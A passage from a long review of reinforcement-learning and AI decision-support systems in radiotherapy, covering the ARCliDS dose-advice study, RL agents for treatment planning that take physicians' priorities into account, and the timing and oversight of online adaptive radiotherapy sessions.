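| Lung, one doctor's decision | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Liver, one doctor's decision | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Lung, average of all the doctors | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Liver, average of all the doctors | 0.52 | 0.66 |

The increase is consistent, but the confidence intervals overlap widely. Even with advice, consistent differences between patients accounted for only about 20% of the variation in individual decisions.

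Doctors also tended to choose a final dose closer to the agent's when they gave its recommendation a higher trust rating, with a correlation of 0.59 for lung and 0.70 for liver. But the rating ran from 0 to 5 points. Three points were for finding the predicted outcomes and the two sets of error margins reasonable, and the other two were for agreeing with the recommended dose range, so some of the correlation comes from counting agreement in both measures. One of the two doctors who changed no lung decisions gave every recommendation the full 5 points, so a high rating did not always mean that the advice changed a decision.

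The other doctor explained the refusal in a comment on one lung patient, writing that several large randomised trials had found no benefit from raising the dose, so "it's hard to have any confidence in these recommendations". A later publication supports this objection. In *Primary Results of NRG-RTOG1106/ECOG-ACRIN 6697*, Kong, Hu and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned lung cancer patients to a standard course of 60 Gy or an adaptive course, with an extra dose to the parts of the tumour still active on a mid-treatment PET scan. The adaptive group received an average of 71 Gy. After two years, 59.5% of the standard group and 54.6% of the adaptive group had no progression in or near the treated area, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In an earlier trial cited in the report, a uniformly high dose did harm.

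Some patients may benefit from a higher dose even if patients on average do not, and ARCliDS is meant to find them. But in Kong and colleagues' trial, the change in tumour activity between the two PET scans did not predict whose cancer would progress. ARCliDS combines other PET features with blood and genetic markers, which might predict this better, though nobody has shown this in a trial. Still, when clinicians changed their lung cancer decisions in the ARCliDS study, they raised the dose in 31 of 41 cases.

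The same doctor accepted advice on liver cancer. For one patient, the doctor first chose 7 Gy per fraction, and ARCliDS recommended 4.2 Gy. The doctor moved to 4 Gy, noting that tumor control probability was almost identical at every dose, and suggested adding an option to leave out the last two fractions. ARCliDS cannot recommend that because the system changes only the dose per fraction.

The doctor's conclusion relies on a chart that may be wrong. Treatment had controlled the tumours of 95 of the 99 liver patients in the original data, so the model predicted a high TCP for everyone and hardly lowered it at low doses. Four failures are too few to show how much tumour control a patient would lose at 4 Gy. This gap is potentially dangerous because 25 of the 34 changed liver decisions lowered the dose.

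Doctors also raised harms that the model leaves out. When explaining their unassisted lung decisions, they mentioned organs at risk nine times, mainly the oesophagus, but the only harm the lung version predicts is lung inflammation. A doctor who rejects its recommended dose to protect the oesophagus may be making a better decision than the agent could.

### Why nobody knows which dose was right

Each past patient received one dose, and the records show only what followed it. If a tumour returned after 2 Gy fractions, nobody knows whether 2.5 Gy would have prevented it or whether 4 Gy would have failed too. A biopsy can confirm or refute each diagnosis in a study of AI advice on skin cancer, but no test can show whether a different dose would have worked better.

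When the best dose is unknown, more agreement between doctors does not show that their choices are more accurate. Suppose the best dose for a patient is actually 2.2 Gy, and two doctors choose 2.0 and 3.0 Gy, for an average error of 0.5 Gy. If both switch to 2.8 Gy after seeing that dose recommended, they agree perfectly, but their average error rises to 0.6 Gy.

Niraula and colleagues therefore scored the changed decisions with TCP × (1 − NTCP). If the invented lung patient's doctor had moved from 2.0 to 2.8 Gy, the score would have risen from 0.540 to 0.589, a gain of 0.049. The real changes were far smaller:

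| | Average change in score | Median change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Lung | +0.0011 | −0.0011 |
| Liver | +0.0059 | +0.0034 |

If we read the score as the chance of tumour control without a complication, the average change in lung decisions would help about one patient in 900, and the average change in liver decisions about one in 170. The median change for lung was negative, so at least half of the changed lung decisions made the score slightly worse. Niraula and colleagues interpret the few larger gains as an overall improvement, but a trial would need tens of thousands of patients in each group to detect even the liver effect.

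The scores are also not independent evidence, because they use the same TCP and NTCP estimates that the agent had learned to optimise and that the doctors had just seen on the screen. If the model underestimates how much a low dose reduces tumour control, the agent will recommend doses that are too low, and doctors who follow it will lower their doses and get better scores. The team also drew the test patients from the data used to train the system, so its predictions were probably better for them than they would be for new patients.

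For the same reason, the study provides little evidence about over-reliance. Niraula and colleagues found no sign of it, but they did not include deliberately wrong recommendations like those that some intensive-care doctors accepted in the simulated ward.

The title of Applied Radiation Oncology's news release about the study, *AI Boosts Efficacy of Cancer Treatments but Doctors Remain Key*, overstates the findings. No patient received a dose chosen in the study, so it could not measure whether treatment worked better.

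### Feedback recorded but not used for training

The study collected 144 pairs of decisions with confidence and trust ratings, and 48 written remarks, but none of this changed the agent. The team had calculated and stored every recommendation before the doctors began, and analysed the doctors' answers only after they had all finished. The doctors exercised decision oversight, but only over hypothetical treatment. Clinicians had influenced the agent earlier, through the doses recorded in the trials, the trial goals built into the reward, and experts' review of the 13 measurements.

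The 2023 design includes a learning mode that could run in the clinic alongside the recommendations, and the 2025 study suggests fine-tuning the system for each user. Sun and colleagues had already proposed comparing the physician's dose with the agent's and using the result to improve both. They tried this on the records of 67 lung patients, and their own model predicted a better outcome with the agent's dose for 35 of them. They used those 35 cases to estimate how physicians should correct their doses, so the feedback they demonstrated went from the software to the doctors.

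It would be difficult to train the agent on the doctors' answers from the 2025 study. Their first doses differed so much that the agent would learn conflicting doses for the same patient. Their second doses agreed more, but partly because the agent had influenced them, so training on those would reinforce its existing errors. The doctors' remarks may be more useful. Developers could respond to the concerns about the oesophagus by adding another treatment complication to the model, and to the objection about lung doses by checking the model's predictions against the randomised trials.

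Niraula and colleagues call for a prospective study, followed by a randomised one, because doctors may be more cautious when a real patient will receive the dose. No such study of ARCliDS appears to have been published since. Moffitt Cancer Center offers the software for licensing in an undated description, *21MB059 Adaptive Radiotherapy*, and says an early version is running on an internal server for testing.

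The closest trial in patients tests a different system, software called Deep Profiler and iGray that recommends a personalised dose for lung tumours. The National Cancer Institute lists it as an active phase II study at Northwestern University in Chicago. The software sets the dose before treatment starts, not midway through, and the listing does not describe it as RL. The researchers will consider the approach feasible if 85% of patients receive a dose within 10% of the one projected. They will also track recurrence, progression-free survival, breathing and side effects, but the listing mentions no comparison group treated with doses that doctors chose without the software.

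## Agents that plan radiotherapy for a physician's approval

ARCliDS recommends how much radiation each remaining fraction should deliver. A planner then has to find beam settings that deliver this dose, and RL agents can do much of that work too. Planning software can calculate the dose from any set of beams, so these agents can train more freely than an agent for sepsis, trying thousands of bad plans without harming anyone. The software can't determine which plan is best for a patient, so a scoring rule has to substitute for a physician's judgement during training, and a physician judges the plan before treatment.

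### What a planner adjusts

The treatment machine divides its beams into many narrow beamlets, and planning software chooses their intensities. It looks for the intensities with the lowest penalty, added up over every point in the tumour and the organs:

penalty = tumour priority × (dose − prescribed dose)² + organ priority × (dose)²

A real plan has one such term for every target and every organ, and the planner sets their priorities. Suppose a single beamlet gives an organ half the dose it gives the tumour, and the prescribed dose is 70 Gy. If both priorities are 1, the penalty is lowest when the tumour gets 56 Gy and the organ 28 Gy, which leaves the tumour badly underdosed. Lowering the organ's priority to 0.2 raises the tumour's dose to 66.7 Gy and the organ's to 33.3 Gy. Many beamlets from several directions allow much better compromises, but the planner can't tell in advance which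 priorities will lead to them.

Physicians judge a plan by goals they set, not by this penalty. For example, they may require that at least 98% of the tumour receive the full dose, or that the average dose to a parotid (a large salivary gland) stay below 26 Gy. The planner checks these goals on a dose-volume histogram, a curve that shows, for each dose, what share of an organ receives at least that much. If the plan misses a goal, the planner changes a priority and runs the software again. *Towards human-centric intelligent treatment planning for radiation therapy* (Jafar and Jia, 2026) describes a second loop, in which the physician and the physicist comment on the plan and the planner revises it again.

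### An agent trained on one patient

Madondo, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient-Specific Deep Reinforcement Learning for Automatic Replanning*, used an RL agent to choose the priorities for proton treatment of head-and-neck cancer. Protons stop at a depth that depends on the tissue they pass through. So if a tumour shrinks or a patient loses weight during the course of treatment, the original plan can start to miss the tumour, and staff have to make a new plan.

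The agent's state consists of the dose-volume curves for three target areas and 12 organs. At each step it makes one of 22 adjustments, such as raising the main tumour's priority by 0.2, lowering it by 0.1, or raising the spinal cord's by 0.3. The software then recalculates the plan, and the agent can make up to 15 adjustments. The plan is scored out of 150 for how well it meets the dose goals, and the reward for each step is the change in this score. If the score goes from 120 to 130, then 127, then 140, the rewards are 10, −3 and 13. Ignoring discounting, they add up to the total improvement of 20, so the agent can learn to make adjustments that temporarily lower the score but lead to a better plan.

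Each patient had a separate agent. It practised on the patient's first scan and on two altered copies, in which the researchers had expanded the targets by 2 mm or shrunk them by 3 mm. After 100 rounds of practice, or at most 1,500 adjustments, the agent planned treatment on a scan that staff had taken later in the course. Madondo and colleagues tested two algorithms: deep Q-learning, which estimates Q-values with a neural network, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which changes the policy directly in small steps. For comparison, they also trained agents on ten other patients and asked a human planner to make a plan for each case. These were the average scores in eight patients:

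| Source of the plan | Score out of 150 |
|---|---|
| Default priorities | 120.8 |
| Human planner | 136.3 |
| Deep Q-learning, trained on other patients | 134.5 |
| Deep Q-learning, trained on the same patient | 139.6 |
| PPO, trained on other patients | 139.2 |
| PPO, trained on the same patient | 141.5 |

PPO trained on the same patient it planned for outscored the human planner in all eight cases. Training on each patient is practical because staff take the first scan one to two weeks before treatment starts. But patient-specific PPO scored only 2.3 points higher than PPO trained on other patients, and a training group larger than ten might have closed the gap.

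The comparison with the human planner is harder to interpret because Madondo and colleagues judged the plans by the same score the agent had learned to maximise, as in the ARCliDS study. Clinical guidelines shaped that score and so provided a form of learning feedback, but the paper reports no physician review of the finished plans.

### Why a physician might reject the higher-scoring plan

The first patient in the study shows how a better score can hide a worse result for one organ. The doses are in gray, adjusted for the slightly stronger biological effect of protons:

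| | Goal | Human planner | PPO agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan score | 150 | 130.9 | 137.9 |
| Right parotid, average dose | 26 or less | 34.6 | 23.9 |
| Spinal cord, dose to the hottest 0.03 cm³ | 30 or less | 37.6 | 40.6 |

The score is a sum, so points gained on one organ can make up for points lost on another. The agent's plan gained more points by sparing the parotid and the larynx than it lost by giving the spinal cord an extra 3 Gy. Madondo and colleagues cite estimates that lowering the dose to the parotids by 1 Gy reduces the risk of a permanently dry mouth by about 4%, so the gain could matter a great deal to the patient. But damage to the spinal cord can cause paralysis, and some physicians would refuse this trade.

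Whether a physician should reject a plan may depend on facts the agent never receives. If the patient had already had radiation to the neck, the spinal cord could tolerate less this time, but the plan's dose-volume curves and score would be the same. Jafar and Jia write that even the more capable system they propose might perform poorly in cases of repeat irradiation.

The curves also leave out location. If 2% of a target receives 110% of the prescribed dose, the curve is the same whether this hot spot is in the middle of the tumour or at its edge, against the jawbone. Physicians look for such problems by going through the scan slice by slice. The penalty formula also assumes the patient lies exactly as on the scan, although a small shift can change where protons stop.

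Physicians reject other plans because of preference. For the fifth patient, the PPO agent cut the average dose to a salivary gland under the jaw from the human planner's 67.3 Gy to 37.6 Gy, but the share of the third target that received its full dose fell from 99.1% to 97.5%, just below the goal of 98%. One physician might welcome this plan, while another might refuse any shortfall in a target. Jafar and Jia point out that physicians sometimes reject even plans that meet every guideline, because they would have made different trade-offs between organs.

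Developers can fix some of this by changing the reward. *Automating proton PBS treatment planning for head and neck cancers* (2024) proposed a reward based on the dose distribution in place of the weighted sums that earlier agents used. Fixed limits, which Zhao recommended for prohibited actions, could stop an agent from allowing too much dose to the spinal cord to improve the plan elsewhere. Neither change accounts for what a particular physician wants for a particular patient.

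### Entering a physician's priorities

At Duke University, Yang built agents that plan radiotherapy using the hospital's own commercial software, and later gave physicians a way to state their priorities. *Developing Intelligent Reinforcement Learning Bots for Radiation Therapy Treatment Planning* (Yang, 2026), a dissertation partly published as papers, describes a first agent for head-and-neck cancer with fixed priorities. Its reward gave each parotid gland a weight of 1 and the larynx a weight of 0.4. When both were above their reference doses, lowering a parotid's dose by 1 Gy earned as much as lowering the larynx's by 2.5 Gy.

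Yang trained this agent on 20 patients and tested it on 100. Compared with the plans the hospital had used, its plans lowered the median dose to the right parotid from 15.7 to 12.2 Gy but raised the dose to the larynx from 23.7 to 27.3 Gy. A physician treating a singer might prefer to spare the larynx at the parotid's expense, but Yang would have had to change the weights and repeat a training run of about 15 days to get such a plan. The agent took 12.4 minutes on average to make a plan, which is fast for planning in advance but slow when the patient is already on the treatment couch. Planners like the one in *AI End-to-End Radiation Treatment Planning Under One Second* (2026) would be more useful in that situation.

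The next agent lets a physician choose whether to spare both parotid glands, only the left, or only the right. Sparing both is often impossible when a large tumour lies close to one of them. The choice is one of the 26 numbers in the agent's state. During training, it also changed the reward by lowering the weight of the gland not being spared from 1 to 0.1. The agent learned a different strategy for each option, and the physician can switch between them without retraining it.

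For one patient with a tumour on the right side of the tongue, the physician had asked staff to spare only the left parotid. Yang ran the agent with two settings:

| Plan | Left parotid, median dose (Gy) | Right parotid, median dose (Gy) |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital's plan | 20.0 | 54.2 |
| Agent, spare the left | 12.8 | 57.5 |
| Agent, spare both | 23.6 | 25.5 |

The reward formula shows why the two settings led to such different plans. It assigns each parotid a cost that depends on its median dose, D:

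- up to 20 Gy: 0.4 × (D − 35)
- from 20 to 30 Gy: D − 26
- above 30 Gy: 0.2 × (D − 10)

The agent's second plan lowers the right parotid's cost from 9.5 to −0.5, a gain of 10, but raises the left parotid's cost from −8.9 to −2.4, a loss of 6.5. With both weights at 1, the second plan is better than the first by 3.5. If the right parotid's weight is 0.1 instead, its gain shrinks to 1 and the second plan is worse by 5.5.

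The example also shows a benefit of seeing both plans. The physician had decided not to spare the right parotid. Compared with the hospital's plan, the agent's plan more than halved the dose to that gland and added only 3.6 Gy to the left one. The physician would still have to check the doses to the tumour and the other organs.

Results for the whole test group of 44 patients were less striking. Among the 33 whose physicians had wanted to spare both parotids, the agent's plans gave these glands doses similar to those in the hospital's plans and gave less to the mouth and throat. In the other 11, the gland the agent was supposed to protect received 19.9 Gy, compared with 17.8 Gy in the hospital's plans, but this difference could be due to chance. The hospital had treated these patients with two successive plans, whereas the agent planned both dose levels together, so some of the agent's advantages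 may come from the different schedule.

A switch with three settings can't represent most of what a physician might want. Yang's third system therefore applies the physician's priorities only when it makes a plan, after training is finished. A neural network first learned from 76,800 random adjustments to 40 patients' plans how changes in the planning goals affect doses. To make a new plan, the system predicts the result of each of 12 possible adjustments, scores the predictions with the physician's current weights, applies the best adjustment and repeats the process.

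Suppose one adjustment would lower a parotid's dose by 0.5 Gy and raise the larynx's by 0.6 Gy. With a weight of 1 for the parotid and 0.3 for the larynx, the gain is 0.5 − 0.18 = 0.32, so the system might choose this adjustment. If the physician raises the larynx's weight to 1, the network stays the same, but the gain becomes 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, so the system looks for another adjustment.

In 40 test patients, this system's plans were about as good as the hospital's by most measures. The system is not RL in the usual sense, since it evaluates each adjustment by its immediate result and has no Q-values for later ones. Yang acknowledges that this could make it short-sighted in more complicated cases.

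Neither the switch nor the adjustable weights are learning feedback when a physician uses them, because they change only that patient's plan.

### Telling the planner what to change

Physicians normally explain what they want in words, and a human planner translates their comments into new priorities. Jafar and Jia propose that physicians should instruct the software directly. Their paper, which first appeared as a preprint in October 2025, describes a system with three parts but reports no experiments. Some of the pieces already exist separately:

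| Part | What it would do | What already exists |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Score plans by current guidelines, the physician's past approvals and ease of delivery | Models that predict good dose distributions or rate how acceptable a plan is |
| Execution | Operate the planning software, using the evaluation score as its reward | RL planners for single types of cancer, some of which matched humans in planning competitions |
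| Conversation | Turn a physician's comments into changes to the plan | Language models that adjust priorities, though without an easy way for physicians to give feedback |

The evaluation part would learn from each physician's past approvals, much as a preference model learns from comparisons, and the agent would learn from its score. Jafar and Jia expect the complete system to cut planning from days to minutes.

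Past approvals are an imperfect guide, however. Jafar and Jia cite an analysis of a prostate cancer trial in which 9.1% of patients received plans that raised their risk of complications by 10% more than necessary. Those plans had been approved, perhaps because time was short or nobody knew that a better one was possible. An agent rewarded for likely approval could learn to produce more plans like them. The proposal tries to prevent this by giving priority to guidelines, but guidelines don't settle the disagreements that made personal preferences necessary.

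Nine months after Jafar and Jia's paper, a San Diego team described a working version of the conversation part in *An Evidence-Driven Multi-Agent Compound AI System for Head and Neck Proton Radiotherapy* (Wang, Xiao and Chang, 2026). Their system combines an RL agent with a language model. The agent makes five plans for each patient. The user picks one and types an instruction, such as a request to spare a certain organ without losing tumour coverage. The language model looks for an earlier plan that handled this trade-off better, proposes new settings based on it, and asks the user to confirm them before the software recalculates the dose.

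Wang and colleagues first tried a general language model, which often misread the earlier plans or made changes that were too drastic. They then trained it on 42 example instructions and tested it on eight others, all from a group of 21 past patients. Four of the eight tests show the range of results:

| Instruction | What the table measures | Before | General model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
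| Spare the right parotid and keep coverage | Average dose to the parotid | 28.8 Gy | 26.0 Gy | 21.1 Gy |
| Spare four organs and keep coverage | Share of the target with the full dose | 94.2% | 85.2% | 93.6% |
| Improve coverage and spare one lens of the eye | Share of the target with the full dose | 89.6% | 92.8% | 89.3% |
| Improve coverage and reduce hot spots | Highest dose, as a share of the prescription | 113.3% | 112.1% | 113.7% |

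In the second test, the trained model also lowered the dose to all four organs, while the general model barely changed them and lost much of the tumour coverage. But the trained model did not fully carry out the instruction in at least four of the eight tests. In the third test, it spared both lenses but did not improve coverage. The general model improved coverage but created a hot spot of 121% of the prescribed dose, over the 115% limit. Some of these requests may have been impossible to satisfy together, in which case a good human planner would have told the physician.

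The researchers wrote these instructions themselves, and real physicians' comments may be vaguer. For the training, another language model drafted example answers, the researchers corrected them, and a third model graded the planner's attempts. The training did not include physicians' reactions to the plans. A physician using the system would change the plan on the screen but not the planner's later behaviour. Wang and colleagues also left out the step that makes a proton plan tolerate small errors in position and range, and they acknowledge that hospitals need it.

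Other planners of this kind differ mainly in how much they rely on special training and on criticism from within the system. *Zero-Shot Large Language Model Agents for Fully Automated Radiotherapy Treatment Planning* (2025) uses language models without examples from the task, and *RadOncGym* (2026) describes agents that repeatedly propose, critique and revise plans.

### What physicians chose when patients were waiting

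Madondo, Yang and Wang, each working with colleagues, tested their planners on past patients. A 2021 Toronto study by McIntosh and colleagues suggests that physicians may choose differently when a patient is about to receive the plan. They planned radiotherapy for prostate cancer with a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees and involves no RL. According to the study's abstract, reproduced by cancer.fr, treating physicians compared its plans with human planners' plans without knowing which was which, first for 50 past cases and then for 50 patients awaiting treatment.

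The review *Exploring the Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Management of Prostate Cancer* reports that, overall, physicians found 89% of the software's plans acceptable and preferred 72% of them to the human plan. The median time for the whole planning process fell from 118 hours to 47. But Hospital Healthcare reports that physicians chose the software's plan in 83% of cases in the simulation and only 61% when the plan would be used to treat a real patient (p = 0.02).

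With 50 cases in each phase, the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 39 percentage points. Distrust of machines is unlikely to explain it, since the physicians did not know which plan came from the software. They may have examined the plans more closely when they were responsible for the result, or given more weight to patient details that no score included. Human planners may also have worked harder on plans that a patient might receive. McIntosh and colleagues could not fully explain the drop, but they concluded that simulated tests may not capture how physicians decide when their choice affects a patient. In *AI outperforms humans in creating cancer treatments but do doctors trust it*, an announcement from UHN, the hospital network that ran the study, the physicist Tom Purdie also warned against assuming that laboratory results will carry over to the clinic.

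Physicians still chose the machine's plan more often than the human one, and AuntMinnie's *Will physicians trust radiation therapy planned by AI?* reports that Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto went on to use machine-made plans for most of its prostate cancer patients. Later work has automated more of the process. *A fully automated machine-learning-based workflow for radiation treatment planning in prostate cancer* found that plans made with one click fell within the usual variation between investigators. That is encouraging about the quality of the plans, but the Toronto physicians had also found most of the software's plans acceptable and still preferred the human planner's version in about four cases out of ten when patients were waiting.

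## Adapting radiotherapy while the patient lies on the treatment couch

When staff plan radiotherapy in advance, a physician can ask for changes to a plan and review it again the next day. In online adaptive radiotherapy, the patient is already on the couch, and the day's scan becomes more out of date the longer staff discuss the plan. Clinics accept this time pressure because organs in the pelvis and abdomen change from day to day. A full bladder or gas in the rectum can push the tumour out of the region the original plan covers.

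Clinics use two kinds of machine. CT-guided machines, such as Varian's Ethos, take a cone-beam CT, a quick X-ray scan of the patient on the couch. Magnetic resonance (MR)-guided machines, such as Elekta's Unity, combine the treatment beam with an MR scanner, which shows soft tissue more clearly but usually makes sessions longer.

### One session as a time budget

In *Cone beam computed tomography guided online adaptive radiotherapy for cervical Cancer*, Barten, Goudschaal and colleagues (2026) timed 744 CT-guided sessions for 30 patients in Amsterdam. The last column below keeps a running total of the median times to show roughly when each step ends.

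| Step | Who or what does most of the work | Median minutes | Minutes since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position the patient and take the first scan | Staff | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Outline the organs and the target | Software | 1.4 | 6.4 |
| Review and correct the outlines | Staff | 10.0 | 16.4 |
| Calculate the plans | Software | 2.6 | 19.0 |
| Review the plans, check the dose and approve one | Staff | 3.7 | 22.7 |
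| Take a second scan to check for movement | Staff | 1.8 | 24.5 |
| Deliver the radiation | Machine | 2.7 | 27.2 |
| Take a third scan and help the patient leave | Staff | 3.4 | 30.6 |

Whole sessions took a median of 33.0 minutes, which is not exactly the sum of the median times for the individual steps.

The software first outlines the uterus, bladder and rectum on the new scan. It then stretches the planning scan to fit the new one and transfers the target outlines. Once staff have corrected these outlines, the software calculates the dose that the original plan would deliver to the patient's anatomy that day, and makes a new plan with the same goals and beam directions. A separate program checks the dose before treatment.

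The software took about 4 minutes to outline and plan, and staff spent almost 14 minutes reviewing the results. They had to correct outlines for every patient. Sessions with longer outline reviews tended to be longer overall (correlation 0.73). If planning took no time, a typical session would be about 2.6 minutes (8%) shorter, while halving the outline review would save 5 minutes.

Other clinics divide the time differently. *Diagnostic CT–guided online adaptive radiotherapy for locally advanced colon cancer* and *Quantifying the dosimetric impact of online daily adaptation for MR-guided RT* report medians. Westerhoff, Raaijmakers and colleagues (2024) analysed 4,942 fractions in Utrecht and report averages in *Treatment time and learning curve analysis of 1.5 T MR-Linac workflows*.

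| Treatment | Guided by | Outlining, replanning and checks (minutes) | Beam (minutes) | Whole session (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cervical cancer, Amsterdam | CT | 18 | 3 | 33 |
| Colon cancer | CT | 12 | 3 | 25 |
| Prostate cancer, Utrecht | MR | 26 | 11 | 39 |
| Cervical cancer | MR | 34 | Not given | 65 |

These totals are only roughly comparable, because some clinics start timing when the patient enters the room and others at the first scan. Utrecht also gave its prostate patients about 7 Gy per fraction, four times the standard fraction in Amsterdam, which partly explains Utrecht's longer beam time. When Utrecht staff only shifted the existing plan to match the prostate's new position, without redrawing any outlines, the average session took 15 minutes instead of 39.

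Sessions take longest when staff have to adapt the plan more than once. In *Facilitating 1.5T MR‐Linac adoption*, Michel, Paquier and colleagues (2025) found that MR-guided patients in Brussels spent an average of 53 minutes on the couch when staff redrew the outlines and replanned once. About one session in ten needed more than one adaptation, and those sessions took an average of 73 minutes.

### Who reviews and who approves

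For the first patient in Amsterdam, a radiation oncologist and a physicist attended every session. Later, they supervised the first five sessions of each patient's course, and radiation therapists, the staff who operate the machine, ran the rest. The therapists used a "traffic-light" protocol to decide when to call for help. Supervised sessions took a median of 32.5 minutes, and therapist-led sessions took 32.0.

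Utrecht uses three therapists per session. One looks after the patient and the scanner, one handles the outlines, and one plans the treatment and checks the plan. A physician and a physicist are on call, and the physician reviews the plans afterwards. Other clinics need a physician during the session. At Saarland University Medical Center in Germany, therapists radio the physician to review the outlines. Malygina, Salazar Zuniga and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical experience with an online adaptive radiotherapy for prostate cancer*, count any wait for the physician as part of the adaptation time.

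The difference can matter more than the speed of the software. Westerhoff and colleagues cite a study in which outlining time fell from 20 minutes to 8 after therapists were trained, but a compulsory physician review took up most of the time saved.

Physicians in Amsterdam and Utrecht therefore already delegate much of the oversight of treatment decisions. They set the goals, the safety margins and the rules for when to call a physician, and therapists usually accept or correct each day's plan. In Amsterdam, a radiation oncologist reviewed the outlines from the first five therapist-led sessions afterwards, and experienced therapists reviewed later ones each week and discussed errors at training meetings. This feedback trained the therapists, but Barten and colleagues do not mention using the corrections to retrain the outlining software.

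### What moves while staff review the plan

*Intra-adaptational changes in online adaptive radiotherapy* (Malygina, Auerbach and colleagues, 2025) compared the first scan with a second one taken 15 to 20 minutes later, just before the beam started. The study covered 155 sessions for eight patients with prostate cancer. The bladder grew by 20 to 131 ml on average, depending on the patient, while the prostate hardly changed in size. Pockets of gas also moved through the rectum and changed its shape.

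The patients' bladders filled at average rates of 1.1 to 5.9 ml a minute. At those rates, a bladder would gain 11 to 59 ml during Amsterdam's 10-minute outline review, and 3 to 15 ml during the 2.6 minutes of planning.

Adapting the plan still gave the target a better dose than the original plan would have. For most measures, the new plan met its goal on the first scan but missed it because of changes during the wait in at most 5% of sessions. But the researchers excluded ten of their 18 patients because of inconsistent prostate outlines or poor scans, so results in an ordinary clinic could be worse.

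The uterus moves more. Staff in Amsterdam add a margin of 7 to 10 mm around this part of the target, but part of the uterus was outside the treated region on 8.1% of second scans and in 11.2% of sessions after the beam. Staff corrected for this by shifting the patient, asking the patient to empty their bladder or releasing gas from the rectum. In 27 of the 57 sessions with both a correction and a third scan, part of the uterus was outside the region again at the end. The part outside was usually small. A faster review would shorten the wait, but the uterus would still move somewhat during the beam.

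One way to limit errors from movement during planning is to overlap the steps. In *Ultrahypofractionated radiotherapy for localised prostate cancer*, staff took a second MR scan while finishing the plan. If the prostate had moved 3 mm or more in any direction, they shifted the finished plan to match its new position instead of starting again.

### Pausing or steering the beam

Once the beam is on, there is no time to redraw an organ, but the machine can pause the beam whenever the tumour leaves a set region (gating) or move the beam to follow the tumour (tracking). *Influence of gating and drift correction on prostate cancer treatment margins* describes an MR-guided system that compares live images with a stored template, pauses the beam for breathing or sudden movements, and corrects the beam's position for slow drift. *Use of Motion Management to Model Unmanaged Motion* analyses a patient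 treated with a tracking system, Radixact Synchrony. The patient had the most sustained drift beyond 3 mm among 50 people treated for prostate cancer.

The acceptable delay for such a system depends on how fast the target moves. The gating paper cites prostate drift of up to 4 mm in 13 minutes, or about 0.3 mm a minute. At that rate, a correction made a minute late would leave only a small error, unless gas suddenly pushed the prostate aside.

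Breathing leaves much less time. Suppose a lung tumour moves 15 mm up and down in a smooth four-second cycle, and the beam follows the position it had a moment earlier. The largest error is then

error = 15 mm × sin(π × delay ÷ 4 seconds)

| Delay (seconds) | Largest error (mm) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 |
| 0.25 | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 5.7 |
| 1 | 10.6 |

With a 3 mm margin, this system has about a quarter of a second to take an image, find the tumour and move the beam. Software that predicts the next part of the breath allows a longer delay, as long as the patient breathes regularly.

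A clinician cannot approve corrections made four times a second. A three-minute treatment would involve 720 of them, and even if the clinician could judge each one in two seconds, the approvals would take 24 minutes and each would come too late. The clinician can only set limits beforehand, watch the images and stop the beam if necessary. The same would be true if an RL agent steered the beam.

### A prostate plan in under one second

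*AI End-to-End Radiation Treatment Planning Under One Second* describes a planner that researchers at Siemens Healthineers and its subsidiary Varian built using supervised learning, not RL. Given a CT scan and outlines, one neural network predicts a suitable dose, and another works out the beam intensities at 180 positions around the patient. The program then calculates the dose these beams would deliver, corrects the intensities once, and converts them into positions for the metal leaves that shape the beam.

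The training set contained more than 12,000 plans but came from only 1,122 patients. The researchers stretched, rotated and deformed the scans to create more examples, then made a plan for each with ordinary planning software and a standard template. The network therefore learned to reproduce that software's plans faster, but its training data contained no information about which plans led to better results for patients.

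The researchers tested it on 62 past prostate cases with a prescribed dose of 40 Gy. The dose to the target was as even as in the standard plans. The most heavily irradiated 2% of the bladder received at least 37.0 Gy on average, compared with 35.8 Gy in the standard plans, and the figures for the rectum were 32.5 and 31.4 Gy. Both differences were within the 1.5 Gy the researchers considered acceptable. However, the 62 cases were the validation set, which developers normally use to tune a model, so new patients would be a stronger test. The researchers also mention successful checks at an Indian hospital, but those results are unpublished.

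The one-second figure excludes outlining, because the planner takes the outlines as input. A plan made from a wrong outline will aim the beam at the wrong place, so staff would still have to check the outlines. They would also have to decide whether the balance between treating the tumour and sparing organs suits the patient, and make sure that the patient had not moved. The planner estimates dose using a simplified model of the beam, so staff would need to confirm the dose with a separate calculation. The planner is not for sale, and it handles only prostate treatment without lymph nodes, on one type of beam-shaping device.

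The planner's speed could still allow clinics to offer arc treatments in adaptive sessions. In these treatments, the machine rotates around the patient while the beam is on. Amsterdam and Saarland both avoid arc plans in adaptive sessions because their software takes too long to calculate them, although the Saarland team found that such plans improved the dose only slightly. The planner also has an experimental control that lets a physician request a lower dose to the bladder or rectum and see the result almost immediately. Physicians would be able to explore more options, but comparing them would also take time.

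*One-for-All Adaptive Radiotherapy Planning Agent* (2026) describes a system meant to automate more of the session. A clinician asks the system whether the original plan still suits the day's anatomy and, if it doesn't, requests a new one. The system then converts the cone-beam scan into a planning-quality CT, redraws the outlines, predicts a dose and returns a plan. The clinician still has to judge the result, including the outlines the system drew.

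### Experts' ratings as a reward for image alignment

Staff spend so long on outlines that better alignment between scans could save more time than faster planning. Alignment software stretches one image to fit another, and the outlines drawn on the first image move with it. A common test of the result is how well the images or outlines overlap, but they can overlap well even when the software has distorted an organ in a way that is physically impossible.

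In an abstract for ESTRO (2026), the congress of the European Society for Radiotherapy and Oncology, Harlouchet, Kheil and colleagues used experts' judgement to train software meant to transfer outlines from an MR scan to CT images taken at different points in the breathing cycle. A neural network first aligned 780 pairs of images. Experts then rated how well the images matched in 160 cases, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict those ratings. An RL agent then adjusted the alignment to raise the predicted rating, with penalties for folds and other impossible distortions.

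This is learning feedback, but the experts gave it beforehand, and the agent did not learn during anyone's treatment.

The published result comes from one case, on which the agent trained for 15 rounds of 100 steps. The predicted rating rose and the number of folds fell, while the overlap between outlines stayed about the same. Training aimed to raise the predicted rating, so the increase doesn't show that experts would prefer the new alignment. To find out, the researchers would need to show experts the old and new alignments for new patients without saying which was which. A clinic would also want to know whether staff corrected the new outlines faster.

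### How close RL has come to a live session

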